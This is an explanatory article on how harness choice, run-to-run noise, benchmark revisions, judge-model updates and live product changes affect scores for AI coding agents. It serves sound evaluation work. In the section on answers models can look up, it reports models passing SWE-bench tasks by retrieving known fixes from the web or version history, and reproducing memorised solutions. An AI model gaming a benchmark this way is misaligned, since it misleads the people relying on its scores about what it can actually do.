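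The harnesses differed in how much they helped the model. The minimal one kept the entire history in the context, passed on raw error messages and never retried a failed tool call. The improved one summarised old steps, retrieved relevant ones, described the tools more briefly and retried after temporary failures. The full one also checked the model's work at each step, watched for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state when something went wrong.

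| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness while keeping the same model moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved them by 2.5 to 5. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the variance of a model's scores across harnesses averages 18.48, which is 7.8 times the average variance across models within one harness (2.37).

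Both averages include the interaction, however. Separating it out leaves 0.56 for the models, 16.67 for the harnesses and 1.81 for the interaction. The interaction is the figure that matters for choosing a model. It is about three times the model component, so the ranking of two models should often reverse when the harness changes. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals in nine comparisons, each with two models and two harnesses. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one solved task in 200 attempts, so the evidence for the reversals is weaker than the count suggests.

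The ratio of 7.8 also depends on the experiment's design. Zhang and colleagues picked models that scored within a point of one another on a coding leaderboard, and they deliberately made the harnesses very different. Models further apart in ability, or harnesses closer in design, would have given a smaller ratio. The researchers limit their thesis to comparable models and do not treat the figure as universal.

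The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public project that tests many models in shared harnesses, shows even larger gaps. Zhang and colleagues report that on 50 software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a harness designed for such work, and 34% in HAL's general-purpose harness. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. Absolute scores in one harness were a poor guide to scores in the other, but Claude and GPT-5 each lost 34 points, so Claude's 22-point lead stayed the same.

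Some of the most quoted figures come from a leaderboard published by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. They include the SWE-bench Pro comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 in a standardized harness and in Claude Code, and the finding that six leading models fell within 4.9 points of one another in the standardized harness. The leaderboard also reports that adding a search tool called WarpGrep reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. This reversal is weak evidence that the tool helps some models more than others, because Zhang and colleagues put its benefit at 2.1 to 2.2 points across models. A benefit that uniform could reverse the order of two models only if they were about a tenth of a point apart.

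Public leaderboards are also limited because entrants choose their own harnesses. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list nine entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. Their scores range from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in the ForgeCode harness. A developer can tune a harness to a leaderboard's tasks, so the spread may be wider than a company would see on its own work.

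In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) avoided this problem by running all the tests themselves, using three small open models in six harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each model's scores in its best and worst harnesses differed by 28 to 44 points, and the models' ranking also changed with the harness. In OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 63 tasks and GLM-4.7-Flash solved 42. In SWE-agent, Qwen solved only 22 and GLM solved 51. A team that tested both models only in SWE-agent would have rejected Qwen, which had the best result of all 18 pairings. Zhao and colleagues had to leave out some of the usual steps in two harnesses, which probably lowered the scores there, but neither was OpenHands or SWE-agent.

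Training is one likely source of these interactions. The third model, Devstral-Small, was developed in collaboration with the developers of OpenHands and did best in that harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites an experiment in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when run in another. Models without this fine-tuning varied far less.

A vendor's own harness is not a safe default. Li and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex on three benchmarks, and at least one other harness scored higher on each. Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on two of the three. The best harness varied by benchmark for four of the five models tested. The fifth, Kimi K3, always did best in a coding agent that the researchers built with the openJiuwen framework. When a reply hits the length limit, openJiuwen prompts the model to continue. It resumed 100 runs this way,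 and 48 of them scored above zero.

### When a change of harness makes little difference

Most comparisons of harnesses rely on a single run of each model-harness pairing. But agents rarely do exactly the same thing twice, so a second run in the same harness also produces a different score. *What Does a Harness Buy?* ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs unchanged to measure this variation.

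On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a typical rerun changed 13% of the results from pass to fail or the reverse. Switching the harness also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. Four of the models also ran on a larger set of 445 tasks, which allows more precise comparisons. In eight of the twelve harness comparisons on that set, the results ruled out a true difference of more than 5 points.

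The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show how a single run can mislead. In its first run on the larger set, the model's scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference that a researcher who had done only that run would have reported as a harness effect. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

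Some pairings of model and harness did show real effects. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set, probably because it does not prompt a model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. That ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode instead led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. Because the same harness helps one model and hurts another, these interactions would disappear in an average over models.

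Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks and also found small differences in success. A model's success rate differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, and only the largest difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. But tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of 40, so cost may be a better reason than accuracy for choosing a harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per attempt in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved.

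Small tests make it especially hard to separate harness effects from noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* compared three models in τ-bench's four harnesses, on 15 tasks. GPT-4o scored 0.667 in two of the harnesses and 0.400 in another, a difference of four tasks, and its rank ranged from joint first to last. When the researchers reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in an unchanged harness, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks. The harness may well have affected GPT-4o's score, but one run on 15 tasks cannot establish by how much.

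### How often the ranking survives

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked how well a ranking of models in one harness predicts the ranking in another. They used results from nine HAL benchmarks and estimated, for each one,

ρ = (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n) / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n + σ²_MH + σ²_e/n).

Here σ²_M is the variance between models, σ²_MH is the interaction between model and harness, σ²_IM is the variance that arises because different models are good at different tasks, σ²_e is the remaining noise, and n is the number of tasks. A value of 1 means that the models would compare the same way under two harnesses, and a value near 0 means that the comparison under one harness is almost no help in predicting the comparison under the other.

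As n grows, the terms divided by n approach zero and ρ approaches σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MH). This limit depends on the size of the model component relative to the interaction, which also determined the result in the two-by-two example. The ratio is 0.25/6.5 ≈ 0.04 in that example and 0.56/2.37 ≈ 0.24 in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Hardy and colleagues measure variance on a different scale, log-odds, so their results are only roughly comparable with these two figures.

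The values ranged from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of web navigation, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce published research. These estimates are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. The 95% interval is 0.004 to 0.577 for Online Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. The intervals still do not overlap, so a ranking from one harness deserves much more trust on some benchmarks than on others.

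Adding tasks does little to make a model ranking more reliable when the harness is the main source of uncertainty. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the ranking's reliability by at most about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. For Online Mind2Web, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. A buyer would learn more by spending the money on a second harness.

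*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which examines whether a shorter benchmark can replace a full one, seems at first to contradict this. It selects tasks using the results of agents in some harnesses, then tests the selection on agents in a harness it left out. Across seven benchmarks, the best methods predicted the ranking of the new agents with an average rank correlation of 0.92. They predicted scores much less well, with an average R² of 0.65. On Online Mind2Web, where Hardy and colleagues found the least agreement between harnesses, the rank correlation was still above 0.90.

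The two papers rank different things. Ndzomga compares an agent's place on the short and full benchmarks, using the same model and harness for both. A high correlation shows that fewer tasks are enough to rank complete agents, but not whether a model would keep its place in a new harness. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how reliably the benchmarks rank fixed combinations of model and harness, and their figures of 0.935 to 0.994 agree well with Ndzomga's.

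### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from which harnesses the researchers compared. *What Does a Harness Buy?* compared three finished products that let a model read files, run commands and see what went wrong. Zhang and colleagues included a harness without retries, and Zhao and colleagues included Agentless, in which the model cannot run commands. HAL's general-purpose harness lacked the tools of a specialised one. It isn't surprising that scores differed more in these last three comparisons.

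Finished products can still differ a lot when a model has a habit that one of them handles badly, as Kimi's malformed edits in OpenHands show. The choice of harness can also affect the strongest models. Claude Opus 5 scored from 30% to 57% across the four general-purpose harnesses on Terminal-Bench 4, although Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 93% and 95% in all three harnesses on the larger task set in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. The models are slightly different, but task difficulty more likely explains why one range is so much wider. When a model already scores 95%, a better harness can add very little, and few runs hit problems that a harness could help fix.

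Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. In a locked-harness comparison, every model runs in the same harness, which gives a clean ranking for that harness only. In a factorial comparison, every model runs in every harness, while the tasks, computing environment, grading and stopping rules stay the same. The smallest factorial comparison uses two models and two harnesses, which is enough to show whether changing the harness affects the models differently and whether it reverses their ranking.

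The right design depends on what a team can change. A company that must keep its production harness needs only a locked comparison, run in that harness rather than the one that came with the benchmark. A company that can change both the model and the harness should run the full grid and choose the best pairing, which in the invented example is B in the new harness. Showing that one model is better in general is hardest, because a developer must test in several harnesses and find only a small interaction between model and harness.

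Either design also needs reruns and enough tasks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* calculates that with 45 tasks, a true difference of 13 points between two harnesses would be statistically significant only about half the time. With 445 tasks, a difference of about 5 points would be significant 80% of the time. The cost of these runs varies widely. Zhang and colleagues paid about $216 for all 1,800 attempts in their grid, while Claude Opus 5 in PI cost Li and colleagues about $20 per task, or nearly $1,300 for a single pass through 63 tasks.

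### An old harness around a new model

A locked comparison in the production harness is biased toward the model already in use. Engineers built the harness around that model, and some of its parts are there to make up for the model's weaknesses. A newer model without those weaknesses gains nothing from those parts and may do worse than it would in a simpler harness. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* reports that tuned prompts and tools often stop helping when a newer version of a model arrives, and sometimes do harm.

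In a 2026 account, an engineer at Anthropic describes using one harness with three models in turn. The harness builds complete applications from a prompt of a few sentences, in runs lasting hours. The engineer treats each part of a harness as an assumption about what the model cannot do alone. That assumption may have been wrong from the start, or it may go stale as models improve.

The first part of the harness to become stale was the context reset, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had needed but Claude Opus 4.5 did not. Summarising the history had not been enough to keep Sonnet 4.5 from finishing early, so each reset started a fresh agent with a written handover. This made runs slower, more complicated and more expensive. With Opus 4.5, the engineer used one continuous session with automatic summaries.

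The version for Opus 4.5 had three agents. A planner expanded the prompt into a detailed specification. A generator wrote the application in "sprints", one feature at a time. An evaluator then tested the application in a browser, as a user would, and sent back a list of faults. The engineer compared this harness with Opus 4.5 alone by having each build a program for making retro video games. The model alone produced a game that ignored the player's input, while the full harness produced one that worked, at more than 20 times the cost.

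That expense was a reason to simplify the harness. The engineer first cut it back radically while also trying some new ideas. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered. The engineer then removed one part at a time and checked the effect on the finished application.

During this work, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which was better at planning and at staying on a long task. The engineer removed the sprints, and the new model worked coherently for more than two hours without them. The engineer kept the planner because without it the generator started building immediately and produced an application with fewer features.

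The applications were close to the limit of what Opus 4.5 could build alone, and the evaluator found significant faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could handle many of the same tasks reliably, so for those the evaluator only added cost. It still helped with the hardest parts of a project. When Opus 4.6 built a music production program, the evaluator discovered that users could not move clips along the timeline and that the record button did not record. An evaluator's value therefore depends on both the model and the task, and a team that upgrades its model has to retest the evaluator on the hardest work it expects to do.

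Removing one part of a harness at a time works better than a radical cut because each result shows the effect of a single part. In a hypothetical harness with four parts, the planner adds 6 points with the new model, the evaluator adds 4, and the other two add nothing. Removing all four at once lowers the score by 10 but doesn't show which parts to put back, so a cautious engineer will restore everything, including the two useless parts. Removing each part separately lowers the score by 0, 0, 6 and 4, which shows that only the planner and evaluator are worth keeping. Adding new ideas during a radical cut makes the result even harder to interpret, because the gain from a good idea can hide the loss of a useful part.

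Testing a harness by removing one part at a time can fail when two parts do the same job. If the generator's own checks and the evaluator catch the same bugs, removing either one alone changes nothing, so an engineer might discard both. The engineer can avoid this by testing each new removal on the already reduced harness, where removing the second part lets the bugs through. The final harness can still depend on which part the engineer removed first.

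*What Does a Harness Buy?* may contain an example of this. Researchers ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on the 45 hardest tasks, once without the file-editing tools and once without the shell, which runs commands. Each time, the number of tasks solved differed by at most one from the result with the unmodified harness. But a model can edit files through the shell, and the researchers never removed both, so the experiment does not show that the model could manage without any means of editing.

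Anthropic's account is limited as evidence because one engineer judged the applications, mostly from single runs, and it gives no scores for the harness with and without each part. It also describes no run of Opus 4.6 with the sprints, so it shows that the new model could work without them but not whether they would have helped or hurt. A team with a stable set of test tasks could fill that gap by running the old and new models in both the old harness and the trimmed one, with reruns. The two-by-two comparison would also show how much of any improvement came from the new model and how much from the simpler harness.

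## When the benchmark itself changes

A team deciding whether to replace last year's model often compares two scores from the same benchmark, measured months apart. The comparison is fair only if the benchmark did not change in between. Evaluation drift is a change in what a test measures while its name stays the same. It has four main sources: outside services and software that the tasks depend on, the computers that run the test, the ways a model can reach the answer, and the grader. A change in any of these can move a score even if the model and its harness have not changed.

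### Tasks that depend on the outside world

The first version of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, included a task called download-youtube. YouTube kept changing its bot protections, so a solution that worked one day might fail the next (Terminal-Bench, 2025). Version 2.0 came with ready-made copies of each task's software, but agents still had internet access, and whatever they fetched could change.

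In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Nine had broken because something outside the benchmark had changed. Eight allowed too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. Others had instructions that did not match their tests. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), the full paper on the repairs, reports that outside changes affected 43% of the 28 tasks, or 12 rather than nine, so the two accounts must classify some tasks differently. It also reports that instructions and tests did not match in 57%. In one such task, the test failed any agent that changed even one byte of a database file, although the instructions did not prohibit this.

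Most of the model-harness pairs that the benchmark's developers tested scored higher on version 2.1. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1 points. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re), a shorter paper on the same audit, compared 19 agents on both versions and found a rank correlation of 0.958. The order of the agents hardly changed, but anyone comparing a new model's score on 2.1 with an old model's score on 2.0 could mistake up to 12 points from repairs to the benchmark for progress in the models. A rule such as "deploy anything above 70%" would also have become easier to pass.

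Version 3.0 then introduced 74 harder tasks, and Claude Fable 5's score fell from 83.8% on version 2.1 to 33.8%. Readers are unlikely to mistake a drop that large for a decline in the model itself. Scores on version 4.0, released by late August 2026, are easier to misread because it kept most of the same tasks. According to Terminal-Bench, version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks, recalibrated processing power and memory, and gave every task an eight-hour time limit. It also removed eight tasks: two that all the latest models always solved, two that models refused to do, two with public solutions, and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

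Removing tasks that every model solves lowers all the scores. A model that solves 26 of 74 tasks scores 35.1%. If two of the tasks it always solves are removed, it solves 24 of 72 and scores 33.3%, even though its ability hasn't changed.

The developers now number versions by what users must do with old results. An increase in the first number means rerunning every agent, because the tasks or their resources have changed. An increase in the second means regrading saved work, and an increase in the third leaves old scores valid. Terminal-Bench explains that regrading is possible because, since version 3.0, the grader has run separately from the agent, on files saved at the end of each attempt.

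Even with more checking before release, benchmarks would still need later versions. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), by a researcher who helped review the tasks, reports that a few tasks passed every pre-release check but could not be solved as written. For some, the time limit was too short even for the reference solution.

### The computers that run the test

Anthropic's engineers noticed that their Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the public leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in the computing setup. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the discrepancy to memory limits. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with a guaranteed amount of memory and a maximum. The engineers had set both to the amount the benchmark recommends, so the system killed any container that briefly exceeded it, but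 the leaderboard's computing provider allowed containers to exceed the limit briefly.

The engineers then ran one Claude model in one harness on the same tasks under six resource settings. The table shows the three that Anthropic describes in the most detail.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as specified | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | No clear difference (p = 0.40) |
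| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising resources to as much as three times the specification prevented crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while the crash rate fell by only 1.6 points, so fewer crashes can explain less than half of the gain. The rest came from approaches that need more memory than the tighter limits allow. When asked to fit a statistical network, some models start by installing large data-science libraries and, under tight limits, run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library. Loosening the limits therefore shifts the advantage from economical models to those that make good use of heavy tools.

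The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Its size also varied between Claude models, and Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models. The company suggests being sceptical of any lead of less than 3 points on an agent benchmark unless the resource settings are known and match.

Time limits can matter much more than memory. Buchanan and colleagues report that switching from OpenAI's Codex to the Terminus 2 harness, with the same OpenAI model, lowered accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by up to 29.9 points, but that a larger budget for each task closed the gap. Some apparent differences between harnesses may therefore be differences in speed, which would not appear under a looser time limit.

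How a model is hosted also affects its score. The research group Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, through different hosting companies. Some hosts cut answers short, some rejected requests because of rate limits, and one did not receive the setting for reasoning effort. Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, so its results overstate the problem for a tester who retries failed requests. The number of tasks can also differ under the same benchmark name. OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems.

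### Answers that a model can look up

SWE-bench tasks come from past changes to real software, and hidden tests check each solution. The original fix is usually public. A model may have read it during training or may find it online during the evaluation, and then the task no longer measures the ability to fix a bug. A newer model can cause this kind of drift even if the benchmark stays the same.

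OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the decision to flawed tests and leaked answers. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test required a function called get_annotation, a name that did not appear in the task description, which caused many correct solutions to fail.

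The 138 problems were the ones most likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% fault rate is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. About 82 of them were faulty, which means at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems were. If all 82 were impossible to solve without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%, leaving almost no room to measure progress beyond the best published score of 80.9%.

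OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, GPT-5.2's reasoning included a new parameter from the software's release notes. The hidden tests required this parameter even though the task description did not. Leaked answers are especially useful when the tests are flawed, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that rejects every other correct fix.

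OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited this benchmark too, using an automated filter that flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI put the share at about 30% in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and withdrew its recommendation.

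These figures imply that the best models passed many broken tasks. On the lower count, sound tasks make up 72.6% of the benchmark, so a score of 80.3% includes at least 7.7 points from broken ones, or at least 14.4 on the higher count. Some of these points probably come from tests too weak to catch an incomplete repair. Reviewers found that fault in 4.1% of tasks on the lower count and named it as the most common issue for 9.4% on the higher one. The remaining points could come from lucky guesses, memory or copying.

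Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer 2.5, measured the copying directly. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Naman Jain describes an auditing agent that read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without knowing which had passed. The agent concluded that Opus had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful attempts, mostly from the web and sometimes from the project's version history, which the test files still contained.

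Cursor then removed the history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%, but the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Cursor competes with the companies whose models it tested and promotes its own private benchmark, so it has an interest in discrediting public ones. But the result is easier to believe because Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost the most.

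Successful attempts that retrieved the repair account for about 55 of the 87.1 points (0.63 × 87.1), but blocking the sources lowered the score by only 14.1 points. If the auditing agent classified the attempts correctly, Opus 4.8 could have solved most of those tasks without looking up the answer. The 14.1 points may overstate the model's dependence on copying, since the restrictions also blocked legitimate research. Jain adds that models copied more when the prompt told them to work without stopping, so the size of the effect depends on the harness.

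SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from their test files, so a score now also depends on when a team downloaded the files. Terminal-Bench 3.0 gives agents internet access but tells them not to look for solutions to its tasks. Its developers call this surprisingly effective, but a model that ignores the instruction would again have an advantage.

### Graders that are themselves models

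A program can check whether code passes a test, but it can't easily judge an essay or a piece of advice, so many developers use a language model as the judge. Providers replace these models every few months, and a new version may give different scores to the same answers.

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) measured how verdicts change between model versions, using submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. Twenty models reviewed papers on the conference's own form before the organisers had made any decisions. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share that Claude Opus rated on the accept side fell by 52 percentage points between version 4.6 and version 5.5. An earlier and a later version of Gemini differed by 53 points on 60 papers. Rerunning the same version on the study's main sample of 24 papers changed at most five verdicts, so chance cannot explain the gap. The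 two versions of Opus still differed by 79 points on the main sample after being told that the conference accepts about 30% of papers.

However, newer judges are not always stricter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) used old and new versions of three open models, whose weights they could hold fixed, to score research proposals. Each version scored the proposals twice so that they could measure how much its scores varied between runs. The table excludes the small set of proposals they used for calibration.

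| New version of the judge | Change in average score (standard deviations) | Share of the top 30% that changed | Part of that change beyond rerun noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, not clearly above zero | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Gemma's average score barely changed because the new version scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. But the proposals it rated best changed far more than chance would explain. With Mistral, the new version gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, even though its written comments differed from one proposal to the next.

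Zhang and Yang argue that each of these faults needs a different fix. If the whole scale has moved, as it mostly did with Qwen, a team can recalibrate the scores. If the order has changed, converting old scores to new ones cannot restore it, because two proposals that used to tie may now be far apart. The team then has to score everything again with one judge. If a judge gives nearly everything the same score, the team should not use it.

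Sometimes a new version of the judge model changes the results very little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of MiniMax's models on four sets of human judgements. Accuracy differed by at most 2.2 points between neighbouring releases on the three sets of paired answers, and none of the differences on any set was statistically significant. This may be partly because the judge only had to choose the better of two answers on those three sets, and a judge that becomes equally stricter about both will still make the same choice. A developer who only needs to rank systems can therefore reduce this kind of drift by asking for comparisons instead of scores.

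### How much a score moves when nothing has changed

Before blaming a benchmark for a change in scores, a team needs to know how much scores vary between identical runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two harnesses at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in total.

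The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. One model, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 31.4% in the simpler harness, but a researcher who ran it once could have reported anything from 28.8% to 32.4%. The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points. Runs still varied with the temperature set to zero, which should in theory make a model produce identical output each time. Rounding and the way servers group requests still cause small differences.

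Agents amplify such differences because every step depends on the ones before it. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B produced the same 93 tokens, then wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

The number of runs that each agent needs follows from the standard formula for comparing two averages. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points at the usual 5% significance level,

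n ≈ 15.7 (σ/δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ = 1.5, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs of each agent and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. A 5-point difference takes only two. These figures cover variation between runs on the same tasks, and a team that wants to generalise to other tasks also has to allow for the choice of tasks.

### Anchor runs

An anchor run measures how far a benchmark has moved by testing an unchanged older model on the new version. Suppose that the older model scored 60 on the old version and scores 66 on the new one, where a candidate to replace it scores 69. The candidate appears to be 9 points better than the old published score, but

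69 − 60 = (69 − 66) + (66 − 60) = 3 + 6.

Of the nine-point difference in score, six points come from the change in the benchmark and three from the candidate model. The evaluation harness has to stay the same throughout, or the effect of changing it will be counted in the six points attributed to the benchmark.

The old score of 60 may be out of date. If a website that some tasks rely on has changed, the older model might score only 57 on the old version of the benchmark today. Comparing 66 with the recorded 60 shows the whole change since that score was published, while comparing it with 57 shows the effect of the repairs alone. The recorded score is the right one to use when correcting a published score.

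The same method works for judges if the answers are held fixed instead of the model. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark student essays. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered scores by an average of 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, so a school that switched judges between two year groups would have seen a steep decline even if the essays were equally good. Calibrating each version on 100 essays with human marks removed the false decline on average, with a typical error of about 7 points. Marking 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, but the smallest, a 19-point shift, needed about 100 essays.

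Fixed answers can also show whether a fall in live scores comes from the product or from its judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a method in which the current judge regularly scores old answers that humans have already scored. A worse product cannot affect those answers, so a change in their scores must come from the judge. In tests with a real change of judge version, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs.

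Anchor runs are noisy. With one run per score and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% margin on the difference between two scores is about 4.2 points. In the example, the benchmark's share could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points, and the candidate's 3-point lead might not exist. The two errors are linked because an anchor run that scores high by chance makes the benchmark's share look too large and the candidate's lead too small. Averaging nine runs for each score would cut the margin to about 1.4 points.

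An anchor can also become unavailable. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 before the model had marked any of the English essays. If a team uses an open model and saves its weights, it can keep using that model, and the model can't change without notice.

More runs do not help if the change affects the anchor and the candidate differently. Opus 4.6 rarely benefited from copied answers, so a team that used it as the anchor when Cursor closed them off would have concluded that SWE-bench Pro scores had shifted by less than a point. The team would then have predicted a score above 86% for Opus 4.8. That model had benefited more from copied answers, and it scored 73.0% without them.

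A large change in difficulty causes the same failure. Claude Opus 4.8 fell by 57.8 points between Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 3.0, from 78.9% to 21.1%. Subtracting that drop from Fable 5's 83.8% on the old version predicts 26.0% on the new one, but Fable 5 scored 33.8%. Correcting in log-odds, which allows for scores being compressed near 0% and 100%, predicts 27.0%, which is hardly better. The harder tasks widened the gap between the two models, and we cannot measure that change from a single anchor model's scores.

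Using several anchors, including at least one recent model, helps show whether one correction works across models. If their scores all shift by about the same amount, one correction is probably safe for similar models. If the shifts differ, old scores cannot be converted, and the team has to run every model it still cares about on the new version. In the example, the candidate's 3-point lead comes from running both models on the new version, so it remains a fair estimate for that version even when the 6-point correction is wrong for other models.

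## Changes to a live product around the same model

A company can make a product worse without changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). In the notation V(M, H, D, G), M stays fixed while H changes. The company may lower a default setting, delete part of the conversation, rewrite the system prompt or install new serving code (the software that runs the model on particular chips). The model usually keeps its name, and readers still associate it with the old benchmark scores.

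### Features computed twice

A model that predicts from tables of numbers needs inputs, called features, that a program computes from raw records. Often one program computes the features for training and another in production. Training-serving skew is a difference between the two programs' results for the same raw record, like the mismatched five-minute averages in the telecom model.

In a hypothetical example, a model flags equipment whose average load over five minutes exceeds 0.80. The sensor sends 0.70, 0.75, nothing, 0.90 and 0.95. The training program fills the gap with the midpoint of the readings on either side and gets an average of 0.825. The live program counts the gap as zero and gets 0.66, so the live system fails to flag equipment that the tested system would have flagged.

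When the live system's code computes a lower average load than the training code would, the change looks like covariate shift, as if the equipment had become less busy. Engineers can tell the two apart by saving the features that the live system computed, running the training program on the same raw records, and comparing the results row by row. Any difference must come from the code. The check needs no labels, but it can't detect a mistake that both programs share.

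A language model gets its input from a harness rather than a table of features. The harness assembles that input anew at every step, and a small change in how it does so can do similar damage. Anthropic documented three such changes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, its account of complaints from March and April 2026. The changes affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls Claude.

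### A lower default for reasoning effort

Claude models can reason before they answer, and an effort setting controls how much. More reasoning generally improves the output but takes longer and uses more of a customer's allowance. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in Claude Code in February 2026 with effort set to high by default. Some users found that it occasionally thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default to medium and explained why in a message inside the product.

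Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, but much shorter waits on most tasks and fewer extremely long ones. The company therefore expected some loss but misjudged how much users would mind it. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people stayed on medium. It reversed the decision on April 7.

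Anthropic writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is true of this episode only if "models" means the weights, because the company knowingly accepted a somewhat less capable product to make it faster.

### A bug that erased earlier reasoning

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for earlier edits are available to the model at each step. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation each time, Anthropic caches the processed text but discards it after a period of inactivity. The first message after a long break is therefore slow and expensive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) relays an extreme case described by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user returns to a conversation of 900,000 tokens and uses a significant part of their allowance on one message.

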